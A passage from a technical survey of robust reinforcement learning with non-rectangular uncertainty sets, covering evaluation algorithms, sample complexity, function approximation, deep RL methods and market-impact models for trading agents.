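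A binary search finds the maximum. For each guess $\lambda$ at the loss, the algorithm computes $F(\lambda)=\max_b\|E_\lambda b\|_q$, where the matrix $E_\lambda$ depends only on nominal quantities and $\lambda$. If $F(\lambda)>\lambda$, the true loss is larger than $\lambda$. (The paper's lemma reverses this inequality, but its algorithm uses the correct direction.) Each step halves the remaining range, so with $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, ten steps reduce it from 10 to below 0.01.

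Whether each step is easy depends on the norm. The general hardness proof doesn't cover these sets, but that alone doesn't make evaluation easy. It is easy for the $\ell_1$ norm because, with $\lambda$ and $k$ fixed, the quantity to maximise is linear in $b$, so the adversary can reach the maximum by putting the whole budget on one row. The builder can evaluate the policy once per state-action pair, with only that row uncertain, and take the lowest result. The conference version, *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), announces the first polynomial-time evaluation algorithm for this case. The preprint's formula for $E_\lambda$ needs correcting for $\ell_1$, because it centres a vector on its mean, as for $\ell_2$, instead of on the midpoint of its range.

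For $\ell_2$, each step must maximise $\|Ax\|_2$ over non-negative vectors $x$ of limited length, which is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices $A$. Kumar and colleagues approximate the maximum from the eigenvectors of $A^{\top}A$. This takes on the order of $S^3A^3$ operations per step for $S$ states and $A$ actions, or about a billion for 100 states and 10 actions. If the approximate maximum is too low, the search underestimates the loss and returns a robust value that is too high, so its answer should be treated like $U$ and is not a guarantee by itself.

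In the $\ell_2$ experiments, all methods had the same computing time. The binary search found much larger losses than random sampling of kernels. A general-purpose local optimiser applied to the formula above did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution. The comparison doesn't show how close any method came to the true worst case.

Limiting the number of states that can deviate also gives a union of rectangular sets. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed letting at most $D$ states depart from the nominal kernel, each within its own range. For a fixed policy, the builder can solve one rectangular problem for each group of $D$ states and take the lowest value. With 100 states, there are 4,950 problems for $D=2$ and about 75 million for $D=5$.

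If the process visits each state at most once, counting the adversary's remaining deviations takes much less computation. Let $v(s,m)$ be the worst value from state $s$ when $m$ deviations remain. At each state, the adversary either keeps the nominal row and continues with $v(\cdot,m)$, or picks the worst permitted row and continues with $v(\cdot,m-1)$. For $D=5$, this requires six values per state. If at most five of the trader's 100 trades can deviate, each by an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.2, the guaranteed total is 997.2, compared with 943.4 if all of them can.

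The counter limits deviations along each path, so if the paths branch, the adversary can deviate in different states on different branches and exceed $D$ overall, which makes the result only a lower bound. If the process returns to a state, the counter counts a permanently wrong row again, and the result may not be a bound at all. Optimising the policy this way also requires the agent to observe how many deviations have occurred. The method is consistent with the finding of Grand-Clément and colleagues that dynamic programming generally needs rectangular sets, because including the counter in the state makes the adversary's choices independent again.

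### Searching for the worst kernel

For other convex sets, Li and colleagues give two search methods that use the gradient of the return with respect to the transition kernel. Raising a transition's probability changes the return in proportion to how often the policy visits the starting state and takes the action, multiplied by the expected return once the transition has happened. Ordinary gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, where the return is lower than for nearby kernels but may not be the lowest in the set.

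The randomised method adds noise to escape from such points. If $\xi$ contains the $q$ uncertain parameters, each step is

$$\xi\leftarrow\text{projection onto the set of}\;\Bigl[\xi-\eta\,\nabla_{\xi}R+\sqrt{2\eta/\kappa}\;w\Bigr],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $w$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and a larger $\kappa$ means less noise. After many steps, $\xi$ follows approximately a distribution with density proportional to $e^{-\kappa R}$, which concentrates on the globally worst kernels as $\kappa$ grows. Li and colleagues prove that the expected return under the final kernel comes within any chosen $\epsilon$ of the robust value. If the expected error is 0.01, for instance, the error is below 0.1 with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

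The number of steps in this guarantee grows exponentially with $q$ and faster than $1/\epsilon^4$. The theorem also doesn't specify its constants, so the user can't calculate when to stop. It makes sense to keep the lowest return found and treat it as another $U$.

Their deterministic method, a form of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, replaces the return with its linear approximation at the current kernel. It finds the kernel in the set that makes this approximation lowest, which is an ordinary convex problem, moves part of the way towards it and repeats. It stops once the approximation promises a further reduction of no more than $\epsilon$, after a number of steps on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$. Its error is at most

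$$\delta_d\,(2\epsilon+\delta_{\mathcal P}).$$

The term $\delta_{\mathcal P}$ measures how far the set is from rectangular. It is the largest extra reduction in the linear approximation that the adversary could get by choosing from the hull instead of the set. The factor $\delta_d$ is the largest ratio between the discounted visits to a state under two kernels in the hull. For an s-rectangular set, $\delta_{\mathcal P}$ is zero and the method can get as close to the exact value as desired.

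The bound can be very loose. In the vendor's problem, the hull reduces a day's income by 0.2, while the true set doesn't reduce it at all. The bound therefore allows an error of at least 0.2, although every kernel in the true set gives the correct answer of 1. The guarantee also requires that every state remain reachable from every other under all kernels in the hull. The four-node network doesn't meet this requirement because its hull contains a kernel that traps the process between C and D. Without the guarantee, the method is still a quick way to lower $U$, especially when run from several starting kernels.

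### Improving the policy

Besides evaluating policies, we need to find a good one. The guarantees for the subgradient methods in the previous section relied on subgradient dominance, the property that a policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most a constant times the improvement predicted from the slope at that policy. If this holds, a policy that no small step can improve must be optimal. An ordinary MDP has this property if the process can start in any state.

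The two-kernel counterexample that Kitamura and colleagues published in April 2026 violates this property. A method that starts at the worse of the example's two policies with a small step size $\eta$ never moves any action probability more than $3\eta$ from its starting value. Such traps can arise when several kernels are equally bad for a policy and a step that helps under one hurts under another.

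Either of two conditions restores the property, again assuming that the process can start in every state:

- Each policy has only one worst transition kernel. This includes all problems where only the rewards are uncertain, even if the rewards are linked across states.
- Among the worst models for each policy, one gives every action in every state a cost at least as high as the others do. This covers sa-rectangular sets, and r-rectangular sets if costs don't depend on the next state.

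Under these conditions, the number of updates needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^4$. The bound contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ at $\gamma=0.9$, so it is of little use for estimating actual running times. The question is still open for s-rectangular sets, though dynamic programming solves those anyway.

Kitamura and colleagues also suggest making the worst kernel unique by giving the adversary a penalty of $\frac{\tau}{2}\|P-P_0\|^2$ for moving away from the nominal kernel $P_0$. This works for linked convex sets if $\tau$ is large enough, but the required $\tau$ can make the adversary harmless. Suppose one state gives no reward, and the adversary controls the chance of moving from it to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. At $\gamma=0.9$, their argument requires a $\tau$ of at least 810. With $\tau=810$, the penalty for moving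 the kernel by 0.2 would be about 16, which is more than the highest possible return of 10.

These results also affect the methods for linked sets described above. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee for policy improvement with a shared budget relies, for its outer loop, on a 2023 theorem by Wang, Ho and Petrik that Kitamura and colleagues refuted. Li and colleagues' method for policy improvement also relies on a gradient-dominance argument, so users should check whether either condition holds. It is sensible to start from the optimal policy for the hull, which comes with a lower bound $L$. Subgradient steps from there and from several other policies may find a better policy, and the brackets show whether they have.

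### Learning the kernel during deployment

An agent may not need to plan for the worst kernel if it can learn the true one during deployment. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) studies agents that maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited time, while the adversary picks one kernel and keeps it. Let $\alpha_P$ be the best average reward attainable under kernel $P$. An agent's regret after $T$ steps is $T\alpha_P$ minus the reward it has collected, and regret is sublinear if its expected value divided by $T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows.

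Wang and Si prove that a policy with sublinear regret under every kernel in the set is robust-optimal, whatever the shape of the set. Such a policy earns a long-run average of $\alpha_P$ under each kernel $P$, so its worst case is the smallest $\alpha_P$ in the set. No policy can guarantee more, because no policy can earn more than this under the kernel with the smallest $\alpha_P$. The agent can achieve this guaranteed average without finding that kernel or even knowing the set, although calculating the average may still be intractable.

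In the three-state example, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1, choosing actions by coin toss earns 0.25 per step. A learner has the same worst case, at $p=0.5$, but it is not conservative in the long run because it learns which action is better. At $p=0.7$, for example, it eventually earns 0.35 per step.

Learning requires that mistakes be reversible. In an example from Wang and Si, an agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the kernel determines which is which. The best average reward is 1 under either kernel, but no policy can guarantee more than one half. Wang and Si rule out such cases by assuming weak communication, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, except states it eventually leaves for good under every policy. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives an s-rectangular set for which no policy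 attains the best guaranteed average. By Wang and Si's theorem, that set can't satisfy weak communication. The assumption also fails for a robot that can break or a fund that can go bankrupt.

The losses from learning are largest in the early steps. For standard algorithms, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10 units after 100 steps, or 0.1 per step, and 100 units after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step. These losses vanish in a long-run average, but they count under a discounted objective, where $\gamma=0.9$ puts most of the weight on the first ten or so steps. Learning also doesn't protect against a kernel that keeps changing.

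Wang and Si reduce the early loss by having the agent test for the worst kernel $P^*$ before it starts learning. The agent begins with the best policy for $P^*$ and, if the observed transitions become too unlikely under $P^*$, switches to a learning algorithm until the end of the current stage. Stage $j$ lasts $2^j$ steps and has a false-alarm probability of at most $2^{-\zeta j}$, with $\zeta>1$, so the expected losses from false alarms have a finite sum. With $\zeta=2$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the total shortfall against the robust average stays below 1 plus $\tfrac43$ of the spread in long-run relative values between states, however long the agent runs.

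This brings back the problem that learning had avoided, because the agent must know $P^*$, which can be intractable to find in a linked set. The proof also assumes either that $P^*$ is unique and the test can distinguish it from the other kernels, or that the starting policy keeps visiting every state. In the second case, the agent could start from another kernel in the set, perhaps the worst one found by a search, and would keep the long-run guarantee but lose the limit on early losses.

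### Which method suits which set

| Set or situation | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, or r-rectangular with rewards that don't depend on the next state | Robust value iteration | Exact value |
| A few parameters shared by many states | Hull, splitting the parameter ranges | Bracket as narrow as computing time allows |
| Short list of kernels | Evaluate each one; improve the policy from several starts | Exact value for each policy, but perhaps not the best policy |
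| Shared $\ell_1$ budget, small radius | One evaluation per state-action pair | Exact value |
| Shared $\ell_2$ budget, small radius | Hull for $L$, binary search for $U$ | Bracket |
| At most $D$ deviating states, $D$ small | One rectangular problem per group of $D$ states | Exact value |
| At most $D$ deviating states, each visited at most once | Counter | Lower bound, exact if paths don't branch |
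| Other convex linked sets | Hull for $L$; deterministic search from several starts for $U$, or the randomised one if $q$ is small | Bracket |
| Fixed kernel, reversible mistakes and a long deployment | Learning during deployment | Best guaranteed long-run average, with early losses |

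## Learning worst-case values from samples and with neural networks

During training, the agent takes an action and observes one next state drawn from the nominal kernel, but it doesn't see the row of nominal probabilities. From many such samples, it has to estimate the lowest expected value over a set of other kernels it has never sampled. This is possible in principle because the nominal row and the definition of the set together determine the minimum. But the simplest estimates are too optimistic, and some sets need far more data than others.

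### Why plugging in samples is too optimistic

An ordinary expected value is easy to learn because single samples are correct on average, but single-sample estimates of worst-case values are usually biased. The three-price row, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and values 8, 10 and 12, has a worst expectation of 9.72 over a chi-square set of radius 0.04. Treating one observed price as the whole row removes the penalty, so such estimates average 10. With two samples per estimate, the average is 9.85. Larger batches bring the average closer to 9.72, but it stays above. The bias is upward for all the divergence sets because the worst expectation is a convex function of the nominal row, so sampling noise in the row can only raise its average.

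The dual formula shows where the error enters. For a chi-square radius $\rho$, the worst expectation is

$$\max_{\eta}\Bigl\{\eta-\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\eta-v(s'))_+^2\bigr]}\Bigr\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. One sample gives an unbiased estimate of the mean square, but not of its root. In the example, the best $\eta$ is 17.07, which lies 9.07, 7.07 and 5.07 above the three values. The root of the mean square is 7.21, while the average of the single-sample roots is 7.07. This small difference halves the penalty and gives 9.86 instead of 9.72.

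The most direct remedy is to collect many samples for each state-action pair and estimate the row before computing the minimum. Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias without storing a model. It draws a batch of random size and takes the difference between the estimate from the whole batch and the average of the estimates from its two halves. It then divides this difference by the probability of drawing that size and adds the result as a correction. In the example, the first correction averages −0.15 and the later ones add up to −0.13. The method requires a simulator that can repeat the same action in the same state.

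Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, avoid this requirement with the identity

$$\sqrt z=\min_{u>0}\Bigl\{\frac{z}{2u}+\frac u2\Bigr\}.$$

The mean square $z$ now enters linearly, so a single sample is enough. With $u=7.21$, the three prices give estimates of 7.58, 9.86 and 11.58, which average 9.72. The agent learns $\eta$ and $u$ along with the values. Until it finds the right $\eta$ and $u$, the average is too low, which is the safe direction for an error.

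### How many samples each set needs

Most sample bounds assume a simulator that returns a next state for any chosen state and action. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the number of samples needed to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{SA\,H^3}{\epsilon^2},\qquad H=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor $SA$ appears because the agent must sample every state-action pair. Halving the permitted error $\epsilon$ requires four times as much data. $H$ is roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting, and its cube reflects how errors accumulate over those steps.

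*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves new bounds for KL sets and lists the best ones for other sets. The table expresses these bounds as multiples of the ordinary sample requirement for $\gamma=0.99$, using the radii matched to one another earlier. Here $p$ is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel.

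| Set | Upper bound as a multiple | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, $\tau=0.1$ | $\min\{1,\,1/(\tau H)\}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chi-square, $\rho=0.04$ | $1+\max\{\rho,\sqrt\rho\}H$ | 5 | 21 |
| KL, $\kappa=0.02$, $p=0.05$ | $\min\{e^{2\kappa/p},\,1+2\sqrt\kappa/p,\,2/p\}+\sqrt\kappa H$ | 2 | 16 |
| KL, $\kappa=0.02$, $p=0.001$ | the same | 2 | 300 |

Learning robust values with a total variation set takes less data than learning ordinary values. The adversary can always move a probability of $\tau$ to the worst state, which limits how far apart the robust values of two states can be. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\tau))$, or about 9 here, compared with 100 in the ordinary problem. Errors in the estimated probabilities of the next state therefore change the value estimates less.

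In the chi-square and KL bounds, the terms with $H$ reflect the extra weight that the adversary gives to bad outcomes over many steps. The other KL term reflects the difficulty of estimating the probability of rare outcomes. For example, if a crash has a nominal probability of 0.1 per cent, a KL radius of 0.02 lets the adversary raise it to 1.2 per cent. There is a 37 per cent chance that no crash appears in 1,000 samples, and the estimated set then rules crashes out. If two crashes appear instead of one, the adversary's limit rises to 1.6 per cent. With total variation, the limit is 10.0, 10.1 or 10.2 per cent for zero, one or two observed crashes, so the error in the limit is no larger than the sampling error in the crash probability.

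The earlier KL bound was a multiple of $H/p$, which is 2,000 for $p=0.05$ and 100,000 for $p=0.001$, so the improvement is large. But the true requirement in the last row could be anywhere between 2 and 300, so it is still unknown how many extra samples rare outcomes require at small radii. At radii around 1, the lower bound of Wang and colleagues also grows as $p$ shrinks, provided that $p$ is small enough, so rarer outcomes do require more samples there.

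For KL radii of at least $\ln(1/p)$, the number of samples required becomes $SA/p$, whatever the accuracy. The adversary can then put all the probability on the worst possible next state, so the agent needs to know only which next states can occur. Seeing the rarest one takes about $1/p$ tries.

### Outcomes the training data never show

An agent that learns online, by acting in the training environment, sees only the states its actions lead to, whereas a simulator may be able to start in any state. Under the worst-case transition kernel, the agent may often visit states it did not see in training. Ghosh, Atia and Wang call this the information deficit in *ORVIT*.

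When an uncertainty set allows outcomes that never occur in training, the lack of data on them can make learning impossible. Suppose that in training the process always stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. A total variation set of radius 0.1 also allows moves into a room that the process never enters in training. The room gives no reward, and only one of its ten doors leads out. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that knew the right door would have a robust value of 9.1. An agent that has to choose doors at random can guarantee only 6.7, however long it trains.

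Researchers therefore add assumptions. A common one is a fail-state, after which the agent receives no more reward. No state is worse, so the adversary shifts probability only to the fail-state, and the agent doesn't need to know about the room. Another assumption limits how much more often the agent visits any state under the worst kernel than under the nominal one. A builder who doesn't know the deployed environment can rarely check either assumption. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, instead change the training so that agents collect data from other kernels in the uncertainty set as well as the nominal one. This requires a training environment that someone can deliberately perturb.

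Chi-square and KL sets only reweight outcomes that can already occur in training, so they exclude new ones. Ghosh and colleagues report that this restriction is enough to make online learning possible without further assumptions. For chi-square sets of radius $\sigma$, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, they give a bound of about $H^5(1+\sigma)SA/\epsilon^2$ steps to learn a policy whose worst-case value is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

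A simple chain contradicts this bound. At each of $n$ steps, a fair coin decides whether the process moves on or leaves for a state worth 1. At the end of the chain, the agent chooses between an action worth 0.5 and one worth 0, without knowing which is which. A chi-square radius of 1 lets the adversary make every move forward certain, so the robust value is 0.5 with the right action and 0 with the wrong one. In training, the agent reaches the end about once in $2^n$ episodes. For $n=60$ that is about $10^{18}$ episodes, whereas the bound, without constants and logarithms, is below $10^{13}$ steps. With a smaller radius $\sigma$ and a nominal probability of moving on of $1/(1+\sigma)$, the agent needs about $(1+\sigma)^n$ episodes, which grows more slowly but still exponentially in $n$.

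Reweighting sets thus also need some assumption about which states the agent can reach in training. An earlier lower bound by He and colleagues supports this, since it grows with the ratio of worst-case to nominal visits. For KL sets, the upper bound of Ghosh and colleagues contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, which exceeds $10^{86}$ for episodes of only ten steps.

### How features can undo the contraction

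When there are too many states to list in a table, the agent describes each state by a few numbers, called features, and estimates its value as a weighted sum of them. After each robust Bellman update, it chooses the weights whose estimates come closest to the new values, a step called projection. The robust operator still brings any two sets of values closer together, but the projection can push them apart again.

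Consider two states without rewards, so both have a true value of 0. Their features are 1 and 2, and they share a single weight $\theta$, so their estimated values are $\theta$ and $2\theta$. From either state, the nominal probability of moving to the first state is 0.9 and to the second is 0.1. The agent fits $\theta$ by least squares, weighting each state by how often it occurs in training. With $\gamma=0.99$, each ordinary update multiplies $\theta$ by about 0.92, so $\theta$ converges to 0.

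A total variation radius of 0.2 allows the adversary to raise the probability of the second state from 0.1 to 0.3. If $\theta=-1$, the estimates are −1 and −2, so the adversary makes this change, and the updated value of both states is $0.99\times(-0.7-0.6)=-1.287$. The best-fitting weight is then −1.089, which gives new estimates of −1.089 and −2.178. Each further update increases the error by 8.9 per cent. The learning diverges because the least-squares fit uses the state frequencies of the nominal kernel while the update uses those of the worst one. This happens even though the set is rectangular and the features can represent the correct values exactly, with $\theta=0$.

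Earlier guarantees excluded such cases by assuming that the projected operator contracts, which ties the permitted radius to the discount factor. For one type of set, Mandal and colleagues note, a sufficient radius is proportional to $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, about 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$. Their own method for chi-square sets works for every discount factor below 1, and learns from one continuing run without resets:

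1. Freeze the current value estimates.
2. Use a stretch of transitions to learn $\eta$ and $u$ for these frozen values, each as a function of features.
3. Freeze $\eta$ and $u$ as well, and use a further stretch to fit new weights for the action values.
4. Clip the resulting values to the range that the rewards make possible, and start again.

The proof compares each round with an exact robust update. The exact update is a contraction, so errors from earlier rounds shrink, and the accumulated error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error added in any one round. The policy that collects the data must keep visiting every state-action pair, and the distribution of states it visits must quickly stop depending on where it started. No feature may be nearly redundant. $u$ also has a lower limit, because very small values would make the updates unstable, and this limit adds a small bias.

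The strictest condition is that the features must represent the result of every robust update, not just the final values, and any misfit increases the error bound. In the two-state example, a chi-square radius of 0.45 gives the adversary the same power as before. Clipping stops the divergence, but estimates that start from a negative weight settle near −61 and −100 instead of 0. The theorem still holds because the misfit makes its error bound larger than the whole range of possible values.

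If the features do fit, the required number of transitions grows as $1/\epsilon^6$, so halving the error $\epsilon$ takes 64 times as much data. Mandal and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with a cliff, using a table instead of features and six million transitions. The ordinary learner did better near the training conditions, where 10 per cent of moves went astray. As this share rose towards 19.5 per cent, the limit of the uncertainty set, the robust learner stayed closer than the ordinary one to the best robust policy.

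### A learned adversary with a temperature

Deep reinforcement learning replaces fixed features with neural networks, whose internal features change during training. The guarantee above then no longer applies, but its building blocks remain useful. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, start from the dual formula for a KL set of radius $\kappa$:

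$$\max_{\eta>0}\Bigl\{-\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\eta v(s')}\bigr]-\frac{\kappa}{\eta}\Bigr\}.$$

They call $\eta$ the dual temperature. The larger it is, the more weight the formula gives to bad outcomes. For the three-price row and $\kappa=0.02$, the best $\eta$ is 0.14 and gives the correct 9.72. An $\eta$ of 0.05 gives 9.55 and one of 0.3 gives 9.64, so a wrong temperature makes the estimate too pessimistic. The method, RAPO, repeats these steps:

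1. Let the policy act in the nominal simulator and record what happens.
2. For each recorded state and action, draw several next states from simulators with different physical parameters, such as mass or friction, and estimate their values.
3. Have a second network, the adversary, predict $\eta$, and adjust the prediction by bisection to meet the KL budget.
4. Compute the worst-case value from the formula and update the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm.
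5. Increase the share of the simulators in which the policy does badly, within a second KL budget.

The printed loss trains the adversary network to lower the worst-case value, although the formula takes the maximum over $\eta$. This matters little if the bisection finds the right temperature, because the formula is flat there.

RAPO was tested mainly on the simulated walking robot Walker2d, where it was more robust than four other methods outside the training range. A harder task used a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a cable. The policies trained with loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m, and were then tested with 0.5 kg, 1 m and stronger disturbances. The comparison methods included PPO-DR, which adds dynamics randomisation; EPOpt, which trains on the share of simulators where the policy performs worst; and RARL, which trains against an adversary that applies forces.

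| Method | Tracking error, training conditions | Tracking error, changed conditions | Crashes, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO-DR | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO lost almost no performance under training conditions. The errors exclude crashed flights, which, if anything, favours the other methods. Kim and Sreenath state that the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but 12 and 16 per cent of 20 are not whole numbers, so the actual number of episodes is unclear. If there were 20 flights and no crashes, a true crash rate of up to 14 per cent would still be plausible.

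They prove that a small error in the temperature changes the worst-case value only in proportion to the square of the error. Their bound for the whole method contains terms that grow with the square roots of the two KL budgets, and these terms don't shrink with more data. The dual formula only reweights the next states it receives, so it gives no weight to a state that none of the sampled simulators produces. This weakens Kim and Sreenath's argument that the formula protects against environments between and beyond those simulators.

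### Robustness added after training

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, leave training unchanged and add the adversary at deployment. They start from an agent that has learned a policy, a value function and several models of the environment. Before each action, the agent does the following:

1. Generate candidate action sequences, starting from what the trained policy would do.
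2. Simulate each sequence in the learned model. After every step, shift the predicted state by up to a fixed distance in the direction that lowers its estimated value most.
3. Cut the simulation short where the learned models disagree too much.
4. Improve the sequences over several rounds, carry out the first action of the result, and plan again.

The builder can choose the radius after training and change it later. Because the radius limits shifts of the state, the adversary can produce states that the model wouldn't predict. Returns fell less than with the original policy in tests on two simulated robots, Hopper and Reacher, with altered masses, friction, damping and gearing. On Reacher, planning without an adversary gave much of the improvement. Without the cut-off in step 3, the method did worse on Reacher than the original policy because the planner exploited errors in the learned model.

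The extra computation may rule out some uses. The simulated Hopper robot makes a decision every 0.008 seconds, but planning 20 steps ahead took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds per decision on the graphics processors tested, and the reported experiments planned 40 steps ahead. For Reacher, planning only five steps ahead was enough and took 0.014 to 0.024 seconds, which is close to real time.

With a horizon of one step, the method amounts to a single robust Bellman update of the ordinary value function. For longer horizons, Herremans and colleagues acknowledge having no formal guarantee. Their adversary minimises the ordinary value of the next state, but it should minimise the robust value. The two values often agree, for instance in being low after a fall, but nothing ensures that they do.

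### Ensembles as uncertainty sets

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can use several learned models as its uncertainty set. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the same data. Each update computes the target value under every network and uses the lowest. The policy then moves towards actions with higher values, with a KL penalty for moving far from the previous policy. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce, which enlarges the uncertainty set, lowers the estimated values and steers the policy away from those regions.

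On 18 datasets from D4RL, a collection of recorded runs by simulated robots, the method averaged 89.1 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. The next best method, PMDB, averaged 88.2. The entire lead comes from one dataset, where the method scored 96.4 and PMDB scored 79.9. The ablation is better evidence that the worst case matters, because picking a network at random instead of the worst one lowered the score on all 18 datasets, by 1.2 to 71.9 per cent.

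Lin and colleagues prove that the exact operator contracts and that exact updates never lower the robust return, but neither proof covers the neural version. They also tested the policies in the environments that had produced the data, so the scores measure protection against estimation error, not against a changed environment. If all the networks learn from replayed prices, they will all predict that the agent's orders don't move prices.

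Chenreddy and Delage compared two ways to use an ensemble of value estimates. The usual rule takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, while their method fits ellipsoids to the estimates. They tested both on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with scores scaled so that a reference policy gets 100. With 1,000 recorded transitions, the ellipsoids scored 97 and the usual rule 69. With 100,000, the scores were 104 and 98, so the shape of the set mattered more when data were scarce. Their method has no finite-sample guarantee yet.

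### Language-model agents

One could apply the worst-case objective to an agent built on a language model. The state would be the conversation so far, and the uncertain kernel would describe how users and tools respond. Gai and Shi mention fine-tuning several cooperating language models as an application of multi-agent learning, but their theorems assume linear features, and they report no experiments with such models.

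The finite-state bounds above have no practical use for these agents, because they grow with the number of states, and almost every conversation is a new state. The choice of uncertainty set would matter as much as it does in trading. A KL set around a simulated user only changes how often that user gives its existing replies, so if none of those replies is deceptive, the worst case includes no deception either.

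## When the environment responds to the whole policy

An uncertainty set describes what may follow each action in each state. It can therefore cover a purchase that raises the next price, as in the order-book example, but not a response to the agent's habits, as when other traders learn to expect a fund that buys every morning at ten. Many real responses fall between these cases, because an order's effect outlasts the step in which the agent places it.

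### How large market impact is and how long it lasts

Traders usually split a large order, called a metaorder, into many small child orders. The square-root law relates the price change $I$ to the size $Q$ of the whole metaorder:

$$I=c\,\sigma\sqrt{Q/V},$$

where $V$ is the day's trading volume, $\sigma$ the daily volatility and $c$ a constant of order one. Earlier estimates of the exponent cluster around 0.5, according to *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange. For futures on the EuroStoxx index, *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) finds the same growth over order sizes that differ by a factor of 10,000.

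*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tests the law on 178 days of trading in Apple shares. The square root fits clearly better than a straight line or a logarithm. Shuffling the buy and sell labels cut the share of metaorders that moved the price in the expected direction from 86 to 51 per cent, so the effect does not come from volatility alone. The constant $c$ is less certain, at 0.69 in the raw data and 0.34 after a correction for bias. With a daily volatility of 2 per cent, an order for 1 per cent of the day's volume would move the price by 0.14 per cent under the first value and 0.07 per cent under the second. Both the Apple and the EuroStoxx results rely on metaorders reconstructed from anonymous trades, since public data don't show which child orders belong together.

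There is no accepted explanation for why the law holds, so extending it to order sizes outside the data is a guess. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) criticises an explanation that equates the average impact with the size of random price fluctuations, because it doesn't explain why a purchase pushes the price up rather than down.

Records from Tokyo that identify the traders show how long the impact lasts. In *The "double" square-root law* (2025), the impact of a child order grows with the square root of its size and then fades in proportion to one over the square root of the elapsed time. A tenth of the effect is left after 100 periods, and a hundredth after 10,000. These two findings together roughly reproduce the law for metaorders. If one child order of fixed size arrives per period and has an initial impact of 1, the total after $n$ orders is

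$$1+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}+\dots+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\approx 2\sqrt n.$$

The sum is 18.6 for 100 orders and 38.6 for 400, so four times the quantity has about twice the impact.

A model with no memory of earlier orders would assign an impact of 1 to every child order. An agent trained on that model learns to split its orders as finely as possible, because splitting appears to eliminate the impact. A wider radius for each state-action pair doesn't correct this, because the adversary still can't make the hundredth order more expensive than the first if both occur in the same state.

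### Adding past impact to the state

The remedy is to make the two orders occur in different states. Let $z$ be the impact that remains from earlier orders, and update it after every action $a$ by

$$z'=\rho z+g(a),$$

where $g(a)$ is the new impact and $\rho$ the share that survives one step. If the next price depends only on the ordinary state, $z$ and the current action, the enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP again. A response to a run of purchases has become a response to one action in one state, which an uncertainty set can hold.

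A single number is enough if the impact fades at a constant rate. With $\rho=0.9$, about a tenth of the impact is left after 22 steps. The slower decay in the Tokyo data has no constant rate, so in principle the state would need the whole history of orders. Several numbers that fade at different rates can approximate this decay. Six of them, with rates a factor of ten apart, approximate an inverse square root to within 10 per cent from step 1 to step 1,000. But a table with ten levels for each of the six numbers has a million times as many states as before, and the sample requirements in the previous section grow in proportion to the number of states.

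The enlarged state also links the uncertainties across states, because $\rho$ and $g$ are the same in every state. A rectangular set still lets the adversary choose slow decay where the agent is buying and fast decay where the agent would profit from the higher price. The bounds on $\rho$ and $g$ have to come from live orders or from studies like those above.

Discounting limits what an enlarged state can achieve. If the agent acts once a minute with $\gamma=0.99$, a reward one trading day of 390 minutes later has a weight of only 0.02. If other traders need three weeks to notice the fund's habit, their response has almost no effect on the agent's discounted return. The state could include a record of the fund's behaviour over those weeks, but training would still give almost no weight to the consequences. The agent would therefore learn as if the other traders' expectations were fixed, even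 though they depend on the deployed policy.

### Stable and optimal policies

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, model this with an MDP whose kernel $P_\pi$ and rewards $r_\pi$ are functions of the deployed policy $\pi$. Let $V(\pi',\pi)$ be the value of following policy $\pi'$ in the environment that $\pi$ creates. Two definitions of a good policy then come apart:

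- A policy $\pi$ is performatively stable if $V(\pi,\pi)\ge V(\pi',\pi)$ for every $\pi'$. No other policy does better in the environment that $\pi$ has created.
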